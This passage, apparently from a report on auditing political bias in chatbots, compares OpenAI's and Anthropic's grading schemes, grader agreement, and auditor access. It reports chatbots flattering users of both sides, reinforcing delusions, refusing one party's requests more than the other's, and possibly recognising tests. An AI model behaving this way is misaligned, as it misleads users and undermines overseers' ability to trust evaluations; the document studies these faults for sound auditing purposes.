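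Questions of value are harder, because a user may reasonably ask for the best case for their own side. An auditor can still check whether the model treats users on both sides the same way. Whether or not models should adapt to users, Grok 4.3 fails this check on abortion, because only conservatives received answers that moved towards their views. Developers' published rules are little help in deciding what else to require. When Timoneda consulted OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on political answers in July 2026, neither covered users whose politics the model had inferred. Auditors who test such cases have to write their own rule first, and should publish it with the results.

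## Grading the answers

Reading 20,000 chatbot replies would take one person months, so most auditors use a grader model with written criteria. The two main tests that developers run on their own products also work this way. OpenAI described its test in October 2025, and Anthropic described its own in November. OpenAI's grader assesses one answer at a time, while Anthropic's compares the answers to two opposing requests, so the two tests can find different faults.

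### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts. The company took 100 topics from US party platforms and from cultural disputes such as gender roles and parenting, then wrote five questions on each, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". For the border, the neutral question is what part it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The conservative charged version starts from the claim that the country is being invaded, and the liberal charged version describes border policy as racist. OpenAI deliberately made the charged prompts harder than ordinary use.

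The company also wrote reference answers that show the objectivity it wants, and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks the answers for five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalises |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing the user's political stance and amplifying it |
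| Personal political expression | Giving political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view or leaving out others, when several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for one side |
| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The grader scores each kind of bias and then gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports "worst-case" scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so these figures overstate how far the models are from the behaviour OpenAI wants.

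The breakdown by prompt is more informative than the averages. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts led to more bias than charged conservative prompts did. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare.

OpenAI limited the test to text answers, left out web search, and started with US English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. The lack of search is a major limitation for election questions.

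### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, made by combining 150 topics with nine types of task. One prompt in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy, and the other for an essay against it. Other tasks include weighing evidence and telling a funny story with a political point.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers by choosing one of three options: A is better, B is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public repository for the test, explains how the score is calculated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can check how likely the grader was to answer C. A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5, and a model's score is the share of its pairs that are even-handed.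 This cut-off discards information, because a pair at 0.51 counts the same as a pair at 0.99.

The grader also gives each answer separate ratings for opposing perspectives and refusals. On the scale for opposing perspectives, 1 is a confident argument with no concessions and 5 is an answer so hedged that a reader can hardly find its position.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (35%), Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). Anthropic first reported Sonnet's figure as 28%, below Llama 4's, and corrected it eleven days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

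Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers mostly US politics and single requests, and gives every topic equal weight however much voters care about it. It also acknowledges that results can vary between runs and that other definitions of bias could produce quite different results. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed, but it tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. GPT-5's 89% may therefore be a poor measure of ChatGPT as people use it.

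The headline score doesn't show which side a model favours. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 pairs, and its score is the same whether those failures split evenly between left and right or all favour the left. Since the test is public, anyone can rerun it and count how often the grader preferred the left-wing or right-wing answer. A sceptical reader would learn more from that count than from the percentage.

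A model that sticks to the facts can also look politically biased when the facts favour one side, as in studies cited in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Anthropic's grader compares the evidence in two arguments, so a model could lose marks for not inventing support for the weaker case.

### Scores of newer Claude models

Claude's scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and a fall in refusals from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came from requests for funny political stories and requests that the model try to convince the user.

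By October, Anthropic's even-handedness score was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, checked five Anthropic pages and found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for this result. It then ran its own test of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, judged by graders from other companies, which passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. These results are consistent with 99%, but the test is too small to confirm it, since even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. The site found a clearer asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which refused to write a Republican's email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and a Democrat's in 1 of 10.

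If the 99% comes from the usual 1,350 pairs, each model failed only about 14 of them. When models score this close to the maximum, the test is of little use for ranking them or detecting further progress, though it may still show when a model gets worse. Measuring improvement would require harder prompts, such as OpenAI's charged questions or those from the partisan askers in the previous section.

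### One pair of answers under both schemes

Suppose a supporter of the 3% rent cap writes to a chatbot that greedy landlords are bleeding tenants dry, and asks why the city won't act. The chatbot replies that tenants have every right to be furious and that landlords treat homes as cash machines, then gives three well-sourced arguments for the cap. An opponent writes that fanatics are about to wreck the city's housing, and asks why anyone falls for it. The chatbot agrees just as warmly that the cap is economic vandalism, then gives three equally well-sourced arguments against it.

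The scores below are invented, but they follow the published criteria.

| Criterion | Answer to the supporter | Answer to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: user escalation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI: asymmetric coverage | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| OpenAI: personal political expression | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI: invalidation and refusal | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI: final score | 0.7 (very biased) | 0.7 (very biased) |
| Anthropic: even-handedness | Similarly helpful, so the pair passes | Same verdict, given once for the pair |
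| Anthropic: opposing perspectives | 1 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Anthropic: refusal | None | None |

A chatbot that tells everybody what they want to hear passes Anthropic's main measure. A careful reader could suspect the problem from the chatbot's low rating for opposing perspectives, but that rating doesn't count towards the even-handedness score.

The schemes can also disagree in the opposite direction. A model might give the supporter a full page with figures and a fair account of the objections, but give the opponent three calm, accurate, balanced sentences. OpenAI's grader will find little wrong with either answer because it grades each one separately. Anthropic's grader compares the two, so it will rate the full page higher and fail the pair. An auditor who has already collected paired answers should run both kinds of grading on them, since doing so costs little extra.

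### What each company published

OpenAI published ten of its prompts, some graded examples and an outline of the grader's instructions that omits the wording under each of its five headings. Without the remaining prompts and the full instructions, outsiders can imitate the method but can't rerun the test or check whether its "neutral" questions are neutral.

This secrecy doesn't provide the benefit of held-out prompts, because the developer has the questions. OpenAI says it built the evaluation to "test and train" its models, so the secrecy only prevents outsiders from seeing the questions.

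Anthropic's repository contains all 1,350 pairs, the topics and the grader's prompts, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Auditors can therefore object to a particular pair, replace the grader, or run the set on a model that Anthropic didn't test. As with any public prompt set, though, a model's score may rise only because it was trained on the prompts.

### How often graders agree

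Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a subsample of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that models are substantially more consistent than people.

Such percentages look better than they are when nearly every pair passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random without reading them. They will both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

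κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

The assumption of 90% is realistic, since the six models' scores average 89.5%. Anthropic reports the actual kappa in its repository as 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between the two Claude models.

Suppose Claude and GPT-5 grade the same 1,000 pairs and each fails 100. With 92% agreement, they disagree on 80 pairs. Claude alone fails 40 of these and GPT-5 alone fails the other 40, so both fail only 60. This means 40 of the 100 pairs that Claude fails would pass if GPT-5 graded them. The graders mostly agree on which models do well, but they agree much less on which answers are biased.

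Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and suggests comparing the models with the human graders instead. But that comparison works only if the humans graded a similar mix of pairs. If they also passed 90% of pairs, their 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.17. If they passed half, chance agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0.70, higher than Claude and GPT-5's. Anthropic gives no pass rate for the human graders, so the claim that models are more consistent than people is unproven.

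It also compared the overall scores different graders gave each model. For even-handedness, the correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. There were only six models, and Llama 4 was a large outlier that could account for much of the correlation.

### Why the graders disagreed about Llama 4

The Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic staff read the disputed pairs for an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. In some pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do the task, saying only that the issue was complex and that people held different views. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs while Claude failed them. In other pairs, both answers were helpful, but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. GPT-5 was more lenient on these too.

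Claude seems to have graded the empty answers correctly. A person who asked for a speech and got a remark about complexity did not get similar help, and paired prompts are used largely to catch this. The pairs of unequal quality are harder to judge, because no two essays are equally persuasive and the phrase "similarly helpful" doesn't specify how large a difference counts as bias. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on how strictly Claude interprets that phrase, as well as on Llama 4's answers.

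Some of the gap may exist because Anthropic could not align the two graders' thresholds perfectly. Claude's verdicts came from token probabilities, which Anthropic could not get from GPT-5. For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 as closely as possible, so agreement on that measure is partly a result of the adjustment.

An auditor could avoid most of this dispute by grading separately whether the model did both tasks and whether the two results were equally strong. Graders should agree more often on the first question, and readers could see how much of a low score depends on judgements of quality.

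### Errors that graders share

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests graders for an AI dental coach, reviews their known weaknesses. When a grader compares two texts, their order can affect its choice. Graders also tend to favour their own text and text that resembles it. In one experiment, two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of a human panel.

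Anthropic's grader may favour an answer because of the order in which the pair is shown, and the remedy is to grade every pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. The results show little sign of crude favouritism towards Claude, since the Claude grader rated Gemini and Grok above both Claude models. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade GPT-5 thinking, which is both a conflict of interest and a technical weakness.

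A political lean shared by all the graders is harder to detect. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders chosen from different parts of the political spectrum. Grok 4.1 was on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The three agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. They then graded three control texts on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-wing text averaged +50.1, the right-wing text −62.3 and the balanced text +15.5. A model that scored +15 might therefore be balanced, and one that scored 0 might lean right. Alternatively, the "balanced" text may have leaned slightly left and the graders detected it. One balanced text isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a few dozen, checked by readers from both sides, could be.

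Grading also gets harder as the slant gets subtler. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three models classify nearly 23,000 answers as for, against or neutral on an issue. Any two of them agreed on 61% to 72% of the answers. Gemma 3 and Command A agreed on 66.5% of all answers but 73.0% of those from the seven downloadable models, which implies about 51% agreement on answers from the three commercial models. The same calculation for Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout gives about 40%, not far above the 33% expected if both graders chose at random. Commercial models may write more guarded answers that are harder to classify, in which case graders are least reliable on the products that most people use.

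Abboud and colleagues compared language-model graders with human annotators on their test of invented conflicts between countries. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.75, while their agreement with Claude was 0.50 and with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, 0.33. In the half of the sample that the researchers drew evenly, without seeking out difficult cases, agreement was 0.81 among the annotators and 0.69 between them and Claude.

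GLM gave models bias scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, on a scale from 0 to 15, but the two graders ranked the models almost identically. A buyer who wants the least biased model could therefore use either grader. The choice would matter to a regulator who set a maximum bias score of, say, 5, because a model that scored 4 with Claude would fail with GLM.

In the same study, the researchers checked the grades by hiding the countries' identities in the prompts and answers and having Claude grade them again. The scores barely changed, which suggests that Claude was responding to what the answers said about the conflict rather than to its own view of Russia or Ukraine. Other auditors could hide the names of parties and candidates in the same way, though a policy such as a rent cap would be hard to disguise.

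### What "less than 0.01% of all responses" allows

OpenAI also applied its grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. The total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans, so the rate among political answers alone would be higher. Calculating that rate requires the political share of responses, which OpenAI did not give. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased (0.01% / 1%).

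Anthropic has published such shares for its own chatbot, Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in an ordinary week, 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% touched on politics on Election Day. The table below uses these shares to show how much bias OpenAI's ceiling would permit if all the biased responses fell within one category. It is only a rough guide, because the shares are of conversations with Claude, not responses from ChatGPT.

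| Category | Share of all responses | Largest share of the category that could be biased |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, on Election Day | 10% | 0.1% |
| Politics, in an ordinary week | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Politics, in the 1% example | 1% | 1% |
| Elections and voting | 0.51% | 2% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 100% |

OpenAI's estimate is reassuring about politics in general, even after the correction, but it provides no assurance about voting advice, because every such answer could be biased without pushing the overall rate above the estimate's upper limit. A rate of 0.01% allows up to 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

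The estimate also depends on the grader. If it catches 60% of biased answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.017%. False alarms are a more awkward problem. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1%, ten times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI must therefore have filtered out non-political responses first or set a high threshold for flagging bias, and a high threshold makes the grader more likely to miss biased answers. OpenAI did not publish the sample size or the score that counted as a sign of bias.

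### Vocabulary, sentiment and framing

Outside researchers have measured slant in ways that don't require judging how helpful an answer is. These measures all have gaps, as do the developers' own.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bias score | Opinions, one-sided coverage, echoing and refusal in a single answer | Weaker help for one side, if each answer looks acceptable alone |
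| Anthropic's even-handedness score | Unequal help and one-sided refusal | Loaded language and omissions that affect both sides equally, and which side does worse |
| Similarity to legislators' language | Partisan vocabulary | Refusals, missing arguments, and slant in neutral words |
| Sentiment towards politicians | Warmth or hostility towards named people | Slant on issues, and whether the criticism is deserved |
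| Framing in news summaries | An interpretive angle on the facts | Which side the angle favours, refusals, and uneven help |

Rozado (2025) combined the vocabulary and sentiment measures with two others to rank 20 chatbots in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. To measure vocabulary, Rozado searched remarks in Congress from 2010 to 2022 for two-word phrases that one party used far more than the other, and kept 1,000 for each party. Typical Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republican ones include "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". Each chatbot wrote 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 short texts about public figures.

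The score compares how often the phrases appear in the chatbot's writing and in each party's speeches:

score = JSD(chatbot, Democrats) − JSD(chatbot, Republicans)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. If a chatbot's divergence is 0.30 from Democrats and 0.36 from Republicans, its score is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06, on the Democratic side. All 20 chatbots scored on that side. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' bias by the company AllSides.

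That is good evidence that the method can order texts from left to right, but weaker evidence of where the centre is. RightwingGPT, a model Rozado trained on right-wing material, used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case an impartial writer would score a little to the left. The measure also counts phrases without regard to the argument around them, so an essay against gun control that mentions "gun violence" six times looks Democratic.

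Rozado used GPT-4o mini to label the sentiment of chatbot-written texts about 290 politicians, judges and journalists as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). On average, the texts were more positive about people on the left. But an accurate account of a politician's corruption conviction is negative whoever writes it, so part of any gap could reflect real differences between the people on the list rather than chatbot bias. The name-swapping audit described earlier avoids this problem by keeping the sentence the same and changing only the person.

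The other two components were GPT-4o mini's labels for the policy recommendations (left, centre or right) and scores on three political quizzes. Rozado combined all four by converting each result into a z-score (its distance from the average model in standard deviations) and taking the mean. Suppose the average chatbot is 0.30 points warmer towards left-wing figures, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A chatbot that is only 0.10 points warmer gets a z-score of (0.10 − 0.30) / 0.10 = −2. It is far less slanted than average but still favours the left. An average of z-scores can therefore rank models but can't identify a neutral one, and adding or removing a model changes every model's score.

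Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth of the 20 in this ranking. Anthropic cited the result as evidence that Claude was less biased than most major rivals' models, in a statement answering claims that its models were uniquely biased. That reading is fair but incomplete. GPT-4o and both Gemini models ranked much lower, but Rozado found a moderate left-wing tilt in Claude and every other chatbot near the top, and cautions that a different mixture of methods might produce a different order.

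Vocabulary and sentiment scores would both miss the "growing scandal" over donkey meat in the first section, because the phrase belongs to no party and names no politician. Pastorino and Moosavi built *Frame In, Frame Out* to detect cases like this. Human writers framed about 31% of summaries on health and science, well below their rate for politics. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate both on health and science and on politics. Smaller models often framed less, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any angle, so a low framing rate is a good sign only if the model also writes well.

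The three graders were all OpenAI models, and their verdicts agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.62. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for grading errors using the method described in the first section. The correction is sensible for estimating an average across many systems, but it limits what the benchmark can show about any one of them. A system whose summaries were all plain and all labelled "not framed" would still get a corrected rate of 16.3%, and no system can exceed 77.8%. A 10-point difference in raw rates between two systems shrinks to about 6 points. The correction also assumes that the graders make the same mistakes on every system and topic, and 320 expert labels spread over 27 systems are too few to check that.

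The labels record only whether a summary has an angle. A model that framed half its political stories to suit the left and half to suit the right would get the same score as one that framed them all to suit the left. To detect a political lean, an auditor would also have to label which side each summary's framing helps, and graders disagree about this more than about almost anything else they score.

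## What outside auditors need access to

Careful grading is of little use if the answers being graded differ from those users get. Most audits test a model through its API, without the system prompt and search tools that the product adds. The provider may also filter the product's replies or send requests to a different version of the model.

A system prompt can affect how a model answers political questions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the one xAI wrote for Grok 4. Under this prompt, the model may ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on a subjective political question, and it should look for sources that represent all sides when a controversial question needs a search. An auditor who gave Grok a multiple-choice quiz through the API, without these instructions, might record "agree" where a user of the product would get a discussion.

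### How far the API and the product differ

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat website. The prompts came from nine standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. They created new accounts, turned memory off, disabled search and other tools where they could, and submitted each prompt to both versions within seconds of each other. They did this five times. The API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and the website's answers varied more between attempts.

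Some gaps between website and API results were much larger. One test measures sycophancy using posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly. It pairs each post with a version that reverses the moral situation, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often on the website than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%), so someone who used the API scores to choose the less biased chatbot would have picked the wrong one.

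Adding the product's system prompt to each API request barely narrowed the gap between the website and the API. Across five models, using versions of the prompts that had circulated publicly, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close it either. The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and outsiders can't confirm that the website and the API ran the same version of a model. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap but doesn't establish its cause. None of the nine tests measured political slant, so an auditor shouldn't treat 3.4 points as the likely error in a political audit.

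In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared long conversations instead of single answers. A language model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, for example about vaccines, or showed signs of mania or psychosis. It ran each of 14 scenarios with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the API and the website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Research assistants graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back.

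ChatGPT-4o behaved harmfully almost twice as much through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation presents both API versions as a way to evaluate the chat product. These ratios are rough because the sample was small and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores). But because the direction of the difference changed between models, an auditor can't correct an API result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

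The API's behaviour also changed over time. In an August 2025 test of the ChatGPT-5 version, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same scenarios and the same API name in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about as much. Different people ran the two tests, which could explain some of this. However, ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the two tests, so a change in the model is the more likely explanation.

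### Slant that enters through search

Political groups in the United States run websites styled as local newspapers. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of how often chatbots cite these sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots. It found that 81 of the answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

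ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The other five chatbots ranged from 37.5% to 54.2%. With 24 answers per chatbot, the margin of error is up to 20 points, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the other five may not be.

The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, but left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. A model with no political lean of its own could produce this imbalance by citing whatever its search returned. The audit counted citations but didn't grade the answers for slant, and a chatbot can cite a partisan site for an accurate fact. The figures therefore show that slant can enter through the sources chatbots cite, and that chatbots failed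 to warn readers about it, but they don't measure how slanted the answers were.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. It built the test around twelve particular sites, so the 48.2% figure is not an estimate for election questions in general.

NPR's reporting supports the broader finding. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half the total. When NPR asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on that site were about McCann. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting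 Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the problem is avoidable even for products that use the web.

Auditors also need to compare chatbots with ordinary search engines, or they may blame a chatbot for what is on the web. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the two cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. An API test with search turned off would not show either result.

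### Five levels of access

Each level of access supports different claims about discursive bias.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What particular accounts received on a given day, including the effects of search and the system prompt | Which component caused a slant, and what other users received | Slow collection, and a risk to privacy if real users lend their accounts |
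| API | How a model responds to thousands of controlled prompts | Whether the product responds in the same way | Query fees, but little new risk to trade secrets |
| Stable old versions | Whether a slant has changed, and whether an earlier audit was right | How the current product behaves | Computing capacity, and continued exposure to old security flaws |
| Aggregate usage data | How many people encounter a slant, and on which topics | Whether the company sorted and counted the conversations correctly | A risk of identifying people in small groups, and disclosure of commercial information |
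| White-box access | Which internal states contribute to a slant, and whether changing them removes it | What search and the rest of the product add | A risk of stolen weights and exposed trade secrets |

An auditor can run a large set of prompts through the API and a random sample of those prompts through the website. If the results for the sample agree, the auditor can more safely apply the full API results to the product. If they disagree, the auditor should limit any claims to the API.

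Auditors can detect changes in a model's political behaviour by comparing it with older versions, as Timoneda did with Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. A company could keep retired models for a few years and open them only to auditors, which would limit the security risk. The web changes too, so to recheck an answer that relied on search, an auditor would also need the pages the chatbot retrieved at the time.

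Auditors need usage data, which only the company has, to estimate from test results how often the public receives slanted answers. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot slants 20% of its answers about ballot measures and 2% of its answers to other political questions. If ballot measures make up 5% of users' political questions, the overall rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. If they make up half, it is 11%.

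Chatbots may also answer test accounts differently from the accounts of long-standing users. For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people put 13 prompts to ChatGPT or Gemini in their own accounts, and compared the replies with API answers from the same models. When the prompt asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers users received. The Princeton audit of the midterms found that memory had a much smaller effect on political slant. The researchers want companies to give auditors anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar mix of people. Realistic profiles would help, because the answers given to profiles the team invented tended to vary even more than those given to real users.

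Conversations about politics are sensitive, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. A company could grade the conversations on its own servers instead of sharing them, and release only totals, leaving out any group below a minimum size. This protects users, but outsiders then have to trust the company's grader and its arithmetic.

The data a company gives researchers through a special channel may not match what its users see. Wang and colleagues point to evidence of this from social media. Auditors with special access should therefore keep testing through ordinary accounts too.

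### Whether auditors need to look inside the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a system and read its outputs. With access to the weights, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, study the model's internal states, and retrain it to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

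Their argument is about AI audits in general, and it is weaker for discursive bias, which is by definition a tendency in outputs. An auditor doesn't need a model's weights to show that it writes a full page for supporters of a rent cap and only a brief, reluctant reply for opponents. If the answers came from the real product and the sample is large enough, the finding is valid regardless of how the model works internally.

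The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is stronger when an audit finds no slant. Suppose a chatbot gives slanted answers to only 1 in 10,000 political prompts, perhaps because it reacts to the name of one obscure candidate. An auditor who chose prompts at random would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, might find the trigger sooner, though they can also miss things. An auditor who sees only outputs can report that slant is rare in the kinds of prompts tested, but shouldn't claim that the model has no hidden slant.

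Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing a finished model from outside is inadequate: models used inside a company before release can be dangerous, the company's procedures are important, and models can recognise tests. The dangers of internal use have little to do with slant in public debate, because voters can't talk to an unreleased model. Company procedures matter a good deal, since staff decide how a chatbot picks its sources and what happens after a complaint. Test recognition matters too, and a model's internal states might show whether it treats a prompt as a test when its answer gives no sign of it.

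White-box access is most useful for explaining a slant. Researchers could look for the internal signal by which a model represents the user's party, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. That would help settle whether models lean left by default because they represent the user as left-leaning, which couldn't be determined from the outputs alone. Anyone can already attempt this on models with downloadable weights. But inspecting the weights would not have revealed the Kalamazoo Beacon, because ChatGPT found that site on the web. Auditors of political slant should get reliable access to the product first, then to old versions and usage data.

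### Bans, costs and withdrawn models

Even the public product is hard to test at scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a company's limit, partly to avoid triggering its bot detection. At that rate, the 24,717 prompts that the Swedish election study put to each model would take about three weeks per model. Wang and colleagues also had to cut six of their tests from 28,659 questions to 858.

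Companies' terms of service may forbid automated testing on their websites, even for research, and a company that detects it can close the account in the middle of a test. Researchers can work by hand instead, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but they had to copy and paste 560 exchanges to produce 28 conversations. The API is faster and permits automation, but the auditor pays for every query and may be testing something that users never see. If the company then withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the test.

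### Safe harbours for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that AI companies make a legal commitment not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for doing so. Longpre and colleagues argue that companies' own programmes for researchers are a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

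The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect abuse. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a company can't easily tell from the prompts whether the claim is true. This is a serious problem for research on dangerous capabilities but much less of one for audits of slant, which mostly use ordinary political questions. A company could protect a test of 2,000 questions about taxes and rent caps without protecting attempts to break its safeguards.

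A different worry with political audits is that a campaign might run a lopsided test and call it research. Screening auditors by motive would let the company or a government decide whose politics disqualify them. It would be safer to protect anyone who follows certain rules, such as keeping to a query limit, leaving other users' data alone, and publishing all the prompts and raw answers. Opponents could then expose a lopsided test by rerunning it.

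If auditors have to register their accounts with a company, the company could give those accounts more careful answers. An independent body could instead hold the list of accounts and reveal it only after the test.

A company that voluntarily promises not to sue or ban auditors may break that promise after an embarrassing result. A legal requirement would be firmer, and European Union law already gives researchers some access to data from large platforms. But protecting auditors from lawsuits and bans doesn't oblige a company to keep old models running or share usage data.

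### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two companies began letting selected outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive material.

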